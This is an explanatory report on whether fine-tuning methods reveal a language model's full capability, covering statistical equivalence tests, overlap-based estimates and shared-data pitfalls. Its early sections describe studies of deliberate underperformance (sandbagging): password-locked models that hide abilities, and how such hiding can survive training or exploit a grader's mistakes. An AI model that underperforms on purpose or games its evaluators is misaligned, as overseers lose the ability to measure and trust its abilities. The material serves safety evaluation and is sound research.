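These limits would matter less if fine-tuning usually recovered a model's full ability. Testing whether it does requires models whose full ability is already known. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training each one to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then fine-tuned each model without using the password and compared its score with the one it got when the password was present.

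The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition problems from the MATH dataset, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), and writing critiques that explain what is wrong with a piece of code. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. For most tasks, the weak model was Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters.

On tasks that require long answers, SFT on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had a different password.

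Code critiques were the exception, because the fine-tuned model stayed well below its score with the password no matter how many reference critiques the researchers used. They suggest that the model could not imitate these critiques well, and that the strong model had learned through RL, which outperformed SFT on the same references. When they trained on the strong model's own critiques, the score came very close to the ceiling. Correct demonstrations can therefore still produce a false plateau if their form doesn't suit the model.

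The researchers also fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model whose answers were often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below the planted ceiling, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. To someone who did not know about the password, this lower level would have looked like the ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this result weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

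RL started from the locked model's poor answers and rewarded the correct ones. Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, as did repeated rounds of training the model to prefer the better of two answers. RL fell short on MATH because Pythia-1B is so bad at these problems that a model imitating it did not find good solutions to reinforce. SFT came close to the ceiling on the same task, so an evaluator who ran both methods would have seen different results.

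A little SFT on mediocre demonstrations often let RL reach a high score in fewer steps. Giving partial credit for code based on another model's rating sped up learning at first but eventually made the code worse, because the highest-rated answers were not always correct.

Later work planted weaknesses in larger models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform and found that training on one correct demonstration restored its full performance. The paper urges caution because password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own, and because it studied only ten models. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which examines deliberate underperformance, reports that SFT recovered some suppressed abilities that RL left hidden.

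### When training removes underperformance

Redwood Research gives conditions that must hold for fine-tuning to remove underperformance, whatever its cause. One is that a model that underperforms on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks, because otherwise training has nothing to correct. Random splitting makes this likely when there are thousands of tasks. But an evaluator with only ten dangerous tasks might put five in each set. If the model underperforms on just one task and that task is in the test set, training never addresses the problem.

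Underperformance must also lead to a higher loss or a lower reward for fine-tuning to correct it. SFT therefore needs demonstrations at least as good as the model's own best work, and RL needs a grader who can tell that work from something worse. Both become harder to provide as models become more capable than the people who test them, and a model may then learn to exploit the grader's mistakes instead.

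Finally, training has to remove the behaviour it penalises. Redwood Research thinks SFT will often do this quickly, because the change may be simple. Developers need very few examples to remove a model's habit of refusing requests, and "do not underperform" may be a similarly simple rule. But rare failures have little effect on the average loss. If a model underperforms on one task in a hundred, correcting this raises its average score by at most one percentage point, even if that task is the dangerous one. Developers may also be unable to train some abilities directly. A model might be able to learn on the job for a month because it has generalised from shorter periods, while developers have no practical way to train it over a whole month.

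The obvious way to check this argument is to fine-tune models that were designed to underperform, but Redwood Research doubts how far the results carry over, because natural underperformance may work differently inside the model. Researchers can also plant underperformance only in abilities they already know how to bring out, so these tests leave out the abilities that are hardest to bring out. Redwood's essay suggests testing several different kinds of planted underperformance. If fine-tuning removes all of them, as the argument predicts, it matters less whether any one of them closely resembles the natural kind.

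Greenblatt and colleagues share some of these doubts. They had trained their models directly on good answers before or while locking them, which may have kept those answers easy to recover. In a toy version of the experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The results may also overstate how well RL works, because the weak model had learned from the strong model's answers, which left traces of good work for RL to build on.

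Tests on password-locked models are more informative when a fine-tuning method fails than when it succeeds. If a method cannot recover a skill that researchers hid in the model and made easy to recover, evaluators have good reason to doubt that its plateau on a harder skill marks the model's limit. Success shows only that the method can reveal an ability that a prompt could have brought out. The attacker claim also covers skills that someone could teach the model, which these tests do not measure.

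### Which failures another method would catch

SFT and off-policy distillation train on answers from another source, while RL and on-policy distillation train on the model's own attempts. So when a method from one pair plateaus, the best check is to try a method from the other.

| Method | What it can miss | Which other method would catch it | What none would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Performance above the demonstrators' level; strategies that no demonstrator shows | RL, if the model sometimes finds the better strategy by itself | A strategy that no demonstrator or teacher shows and the model never tries |
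| Off-policy distillation | Performance above the teacher's level; skills that the teacher shows in a form the student cannot imitate | SFT on better or more suitable demonstrations; RL, if the student sometimes succeeds | A skill that the teacher and the demonstrators lack and the student never shows by chance |
| RL | Tasks that the model almost never solves | SFT or off-policy distillation, if someone can supply correct answers | Tasks that the model almost never solves and nobody available can demonstrate |
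| On-policy distillation (usual form) | Facts to which the student gives almost no probability; tasks on which its attempts go wrong early | SFT or off-policy distillation on correct answers | Facts that are missing from the demonstrations and unknown to the teacher |

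## Checking that the three results do agree

Two runs that score 42 and 43 per cent may have reached the same limit. But poor tuning may have held one of them back, or they may solve different tasks in about equal numbers. An evaluator has to rule out these last two explanations before interpreting the agreement.

### Making the runs comparable

Researchers usually worry that unequal tuning will make one method look better than another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises tuning every baseline with as much care as the new method, and stating the tuning budget. In a ceiling argument, unequal tuning can also produce a false match. If RL could reach 55 per cent but a bad learning rate (the size of each training step) holds it at 43 per cent, it will seem to agree with SFT's score of 42 per cent.

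*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers control tasks rather than language models, reports that scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92 per cent of the cases studied. The ranking of algorithms came close to its final order within 10 to 25 trials, but the best score kept rising. A search long enough to compare methods may therefore be too short to find a ceiling.

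For language models, *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the learning rate had the largest influence on RL results. Evaluators can copy a check from *Frontier Learning* (2026). The researchers retrained two competing methods at six learning rates, and neither scored above about 35 per cent at any of them, so a badly chosen rate did not explain their low scores.

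Compute is harder to match, because RL has to generate its own attempts and SFT does not. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) used equal numbers of demonstrations when comparing distilled models and equal numbers of attempts when comparing RL runs. For a ceiling claim, giving each method enough compute matters more than giving them all the same amount. Each method should be free to use the whole budget, and the evaluator should show that the method's performance levelled off before the budget ran out.

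The evaluator also needs to use the same rule to choose which saved version, or checkpoint, of each model to test, based on scores from tasks outside the final test. If a run's score varies by about 2 points between checkpoints, reporting the best of ten adds about 3 points by chance.

All three models need to be tested with the same scaffold, limits on time and answer length, number of attempts and scoring. When Singh (2026, *Certifying Compressed Language Models*) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23 to 57 per cent.

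The test tasks should be new to all three methods, and some should differ in kind from the training tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, SFT and RL can both become highly accurate on problems that the training data cover, so agreement on such problems is expected. The checklist in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) includes checking for leaked test data and for differences between training and test tasks, running a pilot study, and specifying the type of analysis.

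### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two methods are equally good. A small set of tasks rarely provides enough data to contradict it. With 20 tasks, even scores of 40 and 60 per cent do not differ significantly at the usual 5 per cent level.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming agreement. Before seeing the results, the evaluator fixes a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference Δ is at least that large, |Δ| ≥ m, and the evaluator tests whether the data contradict it. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks separately that Δ is above −m and that it is below +m, each at the 5 per cent level. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for Δ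 lies between −m and +m.

Suppose the SFT model solves 84 of 200 tasks and the RL model solves 86, a difference of one percentage point. The margin is 5 points. In case A, the two models solve mostly the same tasks, and in case B, they often solve different ones.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 78 | 45 |
| Only the SFT model solves | 6 | 39 |
| Only the RL model solves | 8 | 41 |
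| Neither solves | 108 | 75 |
| Paired standard error | 1.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 90 per cent interval for the difference | −2.1 to 4.1 | −6.4 to 8.4 |
| Equivalent within 5 points | Yes | No |

The standard error comes from comparing the models task by task. If p_d is the share of tasks that exactly one model solves and n is the number of tasks,

SE = √((p_d − Δ̂²) / n),

where Δ̂ is the observed difference. In case A, p_d is 14/200 = 0.07, and in case B it is 80/200 = 0.40. An ordinary test on the same data gives a p-value of about 0.59 in case A and 0.82 in case B. Someone who took a high p-value as a sign of agreement would choose the wrong case.

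*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired calculation where practicable. If the evaluator treated the two sets of scores as separate samples, the standard error would be 4.9 points in both cases and neither would pass. Pairing requires a record of which model solved which task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results on 5,000 problems but did not link them across conditions, so it based its claim of equivalence on the averages of three runs.

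### Choosing the margin and the number of tasks

The margin should depend on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. If a developer would withhold the weights of a model that scored 45 per cent, a margin of 5 points is too wide for runs that stop at 42. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its own 5-point margin in a similar way. The groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart, so a difference of 5 points within a group would hardly affect anyone's choice of model.

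That study also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points, which is sensible because whether results count as equivalent can depend heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found five of ten pairs of models equivalent at its strictest margin and all ten at a margin 50% wider. Case A passes at 5 points but would fail at 3, while case B would pass only with a margin of more than 8.4 points.

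*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* also ran the same test on a model with a different design, and the test correctly found a difference. Without such a control, a pass may only mean that the measurement is too crude to separate any two models. The opposite mistake is to treat every detectable difference as important. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models had detectably different scores in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin.

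The number of tasks needed depends on how often the models disagree. Singh gives the formula

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p_d / m)²,

which yields 174 tasks for case A and 990 for case B. He describes this as enough for an 80 per cent chance of passing when the true difference is zero. But both one-sided tests have to succeed, so the chance is only about 60 per cent. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80 per cent and raises the numbers to 240 and 1,371. If the true difference is not zero, the test needs more tasks still.

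Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For a score of about 42 per cent on 200 tasks, that standard error is 3.5 points. A typical pair would therefore fail to show agreement within a 5-point margin even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

Writing more tasks may be slow in a dangerous field, but evaluators can also run the models several times on each task and average the scores. Wang found that random variation in the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest difference that a test could normally detect from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

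The calculated standard error may still be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If case A's standard error were even 40 per cent too small, the interval would run from −4.1 to 6.1 and the case would fail. A common cause is treating variants of the same exercise as independent tasks, which the paper avoids by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

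The paired standard error also covers only the two trained models being compared, so an evaluator has to repeat SFT and RL with several random seeds before claiming that the two methods stop at the same level. The evaluator can claim that all three methods agree only if each of the three pairs passes.

### Which tasks each model solves

Models with equal scores have often solved different questions. Singh collected public results for compressed language models (copies that take up less memory) and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models had not solved the same questions.

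In case B, the two models together solve 125 tasks, or 62.5 per cent, counting each task that at least one of them solves. An attacker who trained both models could reach that score by trying each on every task, if success is easy to recognise, as when a program breaks into a computer. The combined score is therefore a lower bound on the capability ceiling for any budget that covers both training runs and two attempts per task. This puts the ceiling at least about 20 points above either model's own score. In case A, the two models together solve only 92 tasks, or 46 per cent.

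Low overlap doesn't prove that the methods taught different skills. A model that solves a task on half of its attempts can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so two runs of the SFT model might also share only 45 tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples from the same model. If two runs of the SFT model overlap as little as the SFT and RL models do, the headroom is still there, but it comes from making a second attempt rather than using a second method.

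The comparison should also include the base model. If it solves a task that none of the three fine-tuned models can solve, training has removed an ability the model had. The three fine-tuned scores would not reveal this loss if all the methods lost the same tasks. *TailSFT* (2026) measures the loss from SFT on problems that the base model can already reach. It divides the coverage that SFT loses by the coverage it gains, so a ratio above 1 means a net loss on those problems.

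### Estimating how many tasks are solvable

The overlap can also provide an estimate of how many more tasks the methods might solve. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count animals. They catch and mark n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂, of which m already have a mark. If the second catch is representative, the marked share of the catch equals the marked share of the whole population N, so m/n₂ = n₁/N and

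N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

For the fine-tuned models, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks each one solves, and m is the number both solve. The estimated number of solvable tasks is 84 × 86 / 78 ≈ 93 in case A and 84 × 86 / 45 ≈ 161 in case B. Together the models solve 92 tasks in case A and 125 in case B, so about one solvable task would remain unsolved in case A and about 36 in case B.

This capture-recapture estimate assumes that the set of solvable tasks stays fixed, that the grader makes no mistakes, that the two methods succeed independently, and that all solvable tasks are equally easy for a given method. The last two are doubtful for fine-tuning, because tasks that are easy for one method tend to be easy for another.

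The error can be large. Suppose 160 tasks are solvable, and each method has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 80 easy ones and a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 80 hard ones. Each method then solves about 80 tasks, and any two share about 66. This gives an estimate of 98 solvable tasks instead of 160. The estimate is too low even if the methods are independent on each task, because it mostly reflects the easy tasks.

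Software engineers have met the same problem when using capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a program after two or more people have inspected it. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions and that the method underestimates the remaining defects. They propose a correction based on experience with earlier inspections. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

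El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more hopeful, because they asked whether the estimate leads to the right decision about inspecting a program again. They simulated 48 combinations of inspectors' skill and defects' difficulty, with 30 defects each time. The best version was a small-sample correction by Chapman,

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

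which led to better decisions than never reinspecting. It hardly changes the estimates here, giving 93 and 160.

El Emam and Laitenberger point out that a biased estimate can still support the right decision if the error doesn't push it across the threshold. This matters for a ceiling claim because the error is usually in one direction. In case B, an estimate that is probably too low still shows considerable headroom, so the evaluator should keep training. The estimate could be too high if the methods complement each other, for instance if SFT succeeds mainly where demonstrations exist and RL mainly where they don't. But the count of 125 tasks already solved doesn't depend on any assumption about independence.

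In case A, the low estimate does not justify stopping, because a shared blind spot would produce the same result as a ceiling. If 60 of the 108 unsolved tasks required a technique that appears in no training exercise, the counts would be the same as if all 108 were beyond the model.

A third method doesn't remove this difficulty. With three or more samples, statisticians can allow for some dependence between them, but they still have to assume that no interaction involves all the samples at once, as *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) explains in its review of the standard models. A blind spot common to SFT, RL and distillation could be such an interaction.

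Even a complete overlap between two models' successes can be weak evidence of a ceiling. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports results on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A base model solved 23 of them, and a version trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The formula gives an estimate of exactly 23 solvable problems, which would make the other seven impossible. But one model was made from the other, so there is no reason to expect their successes to be independent, which the formula assumes.

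Researchers have also estimated what a single model knows but has not yet shown. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked language models 30,000 times for the names of 20 mathematical theorems and checked the answers against reference works. They used the number of theorems that came up only a few times to estimate how many more would appear with further questions, since a model that is still producing many new names probably knows others it has not yet given. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 compared with 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 compared with 1,189).

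These estimates can be unstable. For Mistral-7B, the same study estimated 1,723 known diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 known human diseases of every kind, although the second category includes the first. Evaluators can still use the basic idea as a warning sign. If a fine-tuned model has solved many tasks exactly once in ten attempts, it will probably solve new ones with more attempts.

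### Equal accuracy with one attempt or many

Since equal pass@1 can hide unequal pass@k, the evaluator should test for equivalence at the number of attempts that the budget allows. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c are correct, an unbiased estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, this gives 78 per cent for pass@5. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 straight into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 67 per cent, which is too low on average.

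Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, gave three related models 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems: a base model, one trained on a stronger model's answers, and one given RL after that training. Training on the stronger model's answers raised pass@k, but the RL did not raise it further. No model's unsolved problems included all of another's, so each kind of training had gained some problems and lost others. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that RL tended to raise pass@1 more, while distillation tended to raise pass@k more.

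RL can change pass@k. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that RL enabled a distilled model to solve 30 problems on one version of a programming test and 23 on another that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. Evaluators therefore have to measure pass@k rather than infer it from the training method.

Two models with matching pass@k curves can still have different headroom. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compared two on-policy distilled models that differed in the direction of the divergence used in training. They scored 48.06 and 47.81 per cent with one attempt, and both scored 92.68 per cent with 64 attempts. After the same further RL, the model with the lower single-attempt score finished 1.85 points ahead.

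### Comparing failures

In case A, both models fail the same 108 tasks, and looking at how the models fail can help an evaluator find out why. The AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* series includes an October 2025 post on reading transcripts, the records of what an AI agent did during a task. An evaluator can ask someone who does not know which method produced each transcript to sort the failures by cause. Useful categories include refusing the task, choosing a wrong plan, making a slip in a good plan, running out of time, and giving a correct answer that the grader rejected.

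If both models run out of time on 70 of the 108 tasks, the next step is to raise the time limit and test again. Failures caused by the scaffold also need their own category. *Learning What vs. Learning How* found that distilling a model on work done through one scaffold could make it perform worse with another. Such a model may fail at a task it could otherwise do because it can't operate the tools.

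Wrong answers are also informative. If two models pick wrong options at random on four-option questions, they will choose the same one a third of the time, or on about 36 of 108 questions. If they choose the same one on 90, the agreement has a common cause, perhaps an error in their training data, a mistake in the answer key or a tempting wrong option. The evaluator therefore needs to read the questions before attributing the agreement to the data.

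If two models fail in different ways, some shared causes are less likely, such as a time limit that stops both. A gap in the training data is still possible, because a model that has never seen the necessary technique may try an unsuitable method on one task and give up on the next.

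## Shared data and shared teachers

When models trained by different methods fail on the same tasks, the training data are an obvious possible cause. Even when SFT, RL and distillation use separate datasets, those datasets often draw on the same few people, exercises and models.

### Drawing up a lineage table

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they trained two reasoning models at the chip company Nvidia. They used different prompts for SFT and RL so that the models could not reuse memorised answers. However, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open-weight model, wrote the SFT answers to mathematics and programming problems and helped to select the RL problems. The researchers dropped programming problems that DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight attempts, and mathematics problems on which its most common answer was wrong. If DeepSeek-R1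 cannot solve some kind of problem, the new models would get neither good demonstrations of it nor practice at it, and a search for duplicate prompts would not reveal this gap.

RL can also inherit data through its starting weights. Many RL runs start from a model that has already had SFT, so that some of its attempts succeed. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave one 7-billion-parameter model the same RL after different kinds of SFT. Its average score on three mathematics and science tests ended at 48.3 per cent after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and at 50.5 per cent after SFT on explanations from a small model trained to explain known solutions. Without any SFT it ended at 40.8 per cent. In the DeepSeek-R1 case, SFT alone had already reached 46.6 per cent, so an evaluator comparing the SFT and RL models would have seen close agreement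 that came largely from the same data. (One test has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves these averages by about a point.)

A lineage table shows such links. For each ingredient of each run, the evaluator notes who or what wrote, selected or changed it, then does the same for each of those sources until no records remain. Suppose that staff wrote 200 seed exercises for the hypothetical computer intrusion test, and a stronger model, T, expanded them into thousands more.

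| Ingredient | SFT | RL | Distillation | Shared ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Base model | SFT checkpoint | Base model | Base model (all three); SFT data (SFT and RL) |
| Tasks | 4,000 exercises that T wrote from the seeds | The same exercises, minus those that T failed eight times | 4,000 other exercises that T wrote from the seeds | Seed exercises and T (all three) |
| Answers | T's answers, corrected by staff | The model's own attempts | T's answers | T (SFT and distillation directly, RL through its starting weights) |
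| Check on answers | Test program | Test program | Test program | Test program (all three) |

The distillation run has its own exercises, but it shares T and the seeds with the other two runs. If a technique is missing from the seeds and T never adds it, it will be missing from all three runs.

The records may also omit a link between two teachers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of many models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking them. An evaluator who used these two models as separate teachers might in effect have been using the same teacher twice.

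### Skills that no training task calls for

If every intrusion exercise concerns web applications, no run trains the model to attack a router's software. Its score on router tasks may stay the same or even fall. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports such a fall in robotics. It used two methods to improve a robot's control system, training with one object in up to 16 scenes. Success in new scenes rose by 36.5 percentage points with one method and 31 with the other. With new objects, both methods did worse than the original system, although one recovered as the number of scenes grew.

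Narrow training can also help far outside its own subject. Wang and colleagues trained their models with a stage of RL on human preferences that excluded all mathematics and competitive programming. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, still rose from 63.1 to 72.3 per cent. Later RL on programming problems added only 2.4 points. In *Forge* (2026), RL on optimisation puzzles made a model better at following instructions.

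A gap in the training exercises does not prove that the model lacks the missing skill. Wang and colleagues attribute much of their model's gain to shorter and less repetitive answers, which suggests that it made better use of programming skills it already had. Unrelated training is less likely to teach a technique that was absent from the model's earlier training.

Cetin and colleagues found that two methods reached similar scores, both below the best available, on countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on countdown puzzles scored 50.8 per cent, and a student distilled on other mathematics and programming problems scored 49.2 per cent. The puzzles solved by RL and a distilled student overlapped by more than 98.5 per cent. Neither training set contained worked countdown solutions, and when the small explaining model wrote some, a student trained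 on them beat both scores. An evaluator who saw only the first two results could easily have put the ceiling too low, at about 50 per cent.

The overlap may be less striking than it looks, because Cetin and colleagues ran RL from both the original model and a distilled student. If they measured the overlap on the run that started from the student, the RL model was itself trained from the distilled one.

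### Errors inherited from a teacher

A student that imitates a teacher closely has to make most of the teacher's mistakes. Let d(a, b) be the share of tasks on which a and b give different answers. Then

d(student, truth) ≥ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher).

If the teacher is wrong on 30 per cent of tasks and the student differs from it on only 5 per cent, the student is wrong on at least 25 per cent. Further training can bring the student closer to the teacher without making it more accurate. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) therefore recommends tracking all three distances to help decide whether to improve the teacher, enlarge the student or change what the student imitates.

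On-policy distillation passes on errors less readily because the student learns only from its own answers. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this with a teacher that made a known error. Students that already made the error in at least 0.11 per cent of their answers rose to at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps. A student that never made it did not pick it up. The threshold differed between models. A student could also pick up an error along with a useful correction. For example, one student often continued lists for too long. Training corrected this, but the student also learned from its teacher to end some lists too early.

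RL after distillation can take a student past its teacher. After SFT, Wang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scored 63.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench, about 10 points below its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. After RL it scored 74.6 per cent, about a point above DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 had helped to select the RL problems. A teacher's score is not a ceiling for every later method, so it cannot by itself explain why an RL run stops at the teacher's level.

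### Whether a second teacher would make different errors

Studies of existing models suggest that adding a teacher from another company protects an evaluator against one teacher's mistakes less than one would expect.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. They used public answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. The average rate was 42 per cent on the first leaderboard, compared with 13 per cent expected from random wrong choices, and 60 per cent on Helm, compared with 33 per cent.

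Having the same developer was associated with about 7 points more agreement on the first leaderboard and 2 points more on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. By Kim and colleagues' regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Strong models from different companies, which an evaluator would naturally choose as teachers, may therefore have many mistakes in common.

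Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the probability expected from independent models of the same accuracy whose wrong answers are spread evenly. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more than chance would predict. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

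In the same study, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller teachers already fine-tuned for each task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two models made different mistakes (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). Their accuracy started at 75.1 per cent on average, and training on correct labels, the usual estimate of their ceiling, added 11.2 points. The researchers calculate that the gain could be 14.1 points if the larger models also learned everything that only the smaller ones got right. No trained model reached that figure, and lucky guesses may account for some of it, but the estimate still gives a reason to doubt that even SFT on correct answers finds the ceiling.

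*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts a number on how little extra models can add. When small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. With n models and an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent models is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so 30 models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, three would be worth about 1.4. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, so choosing another family would not have helped much.

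These correlations do not prove that the models learned from the same text, because the questions or the answer key may have caused them. However, removing suspect questions from the estimation study changed the average errors by only about 5 per cent. The correlations also vary with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors by Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events had a correlation of 0.74, while *Response drift across frontier large language models* found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two on a different set of tasks. An evaluator should therefore compare possible teachers on tasks like those in the test. None of these studies fine-tuned one base model in three ways, so their figures do not measure the correlation between SFT, RL and distillation.

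### Reasoning that the student cannot use

Correct answers from a strong teacher can still be poor training data. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems, changing only which model wrote the solutions. They compared long solutions, with much checking and reconsidering, to short ones. They also compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters to those from a teacher with 3 billion. The scores below are average percentages over five mathematics tests.

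| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Larger teacher | Smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

The 3-billion-parameter student scored between 39.4 and 40.3 per cent with three of the four sets of solutions, but it exceeded this apparent limit when the researchers mixed solutions. One part long solutions to four parts short ones gave 45.9 per cent, and the same ratio of solutions from larger and smaller teachers gave 45.8. About 2 points of the gain came from two or three problems on one small test, but most of the other scores rose too.

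Li and colleagues found that training on long solutions or on a larger teacher's output mainly changed how often the student used words such as "wait" and "but", so a student may pick up the teacher's phrasing without its reasoning. Small models that specialised in mathematics had less trouble, and the researchers suspect that missing subject knowledge is part of the cause. If so, a larger model could have the same difficulty in a field it knows poorly.

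The style of the data can also affect RL. In one of Cetin and colleagues' experiments, the answers for the first stage came from a copy of the model already trained with RL. Training on these answers and then repeating RL gave 38.6 per cent, slightly below the untrained model. When another model tidied the answers' format and structure first, the same procedure gave 43.9 per cent.

Studies disagree about how often this matters in practice. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found no simple rule for matching teachers to students, and models with hundreds of billions of parameters were often worse teachers than one with 32 billion. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the benefits of a stronger teacher could outweigh the mismatch, partly because a stronger teacher supplies more usable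 training data. The paper recommends first checking that distillation improves on the original model, then choosing the stronger of two clearly different teachers. In Li and colleagues' results, every student with at least 7 billion parameters did better with the larger teacher. For evaluators of large models, gaps and errors in the data are probably a bigger concern than its style, unless the model has very little knowledge of the subject.

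### Signs that the data are the cause

One sign that shared data explain the agreement is that failures cluster around skills the training data leave out. To check, someone who has not seen the results should label each test task with the skills it needs and count the training examples for each skill. Suppose 65 of 200 test tasks need a technique that no training example covers. If the models fail 60 of these but only 48 of the other 135, the failure rates are 92 and 36 per cent.

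Such a difference is a strong reason to suspect the data, but the exercise writers may have left out that technique because it is hard, in which case the base model might fail even with suitable training. Clusters can also come from how the test is run. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable clusters in one model's errors when it answered each question independently. Clusters appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on a single model. Evaluators can guard against these effects by varying the seeds, prompts and order of the options.

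Another sign is that the trained models succeed and fail on the same tasks as the teacher. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) samples eight answers to each problem from both the teacher and the student before training, to separate problems that only the teacher solves from those that both solve but the student solves less reliably. An evaluator can run the same comparison on the test tasks after training. If the teacher also fails most of the tasks the students still fail, it may be limiting them. If the teacher solves those tasks, the problem is in how the skill was passed on or in the student itself.

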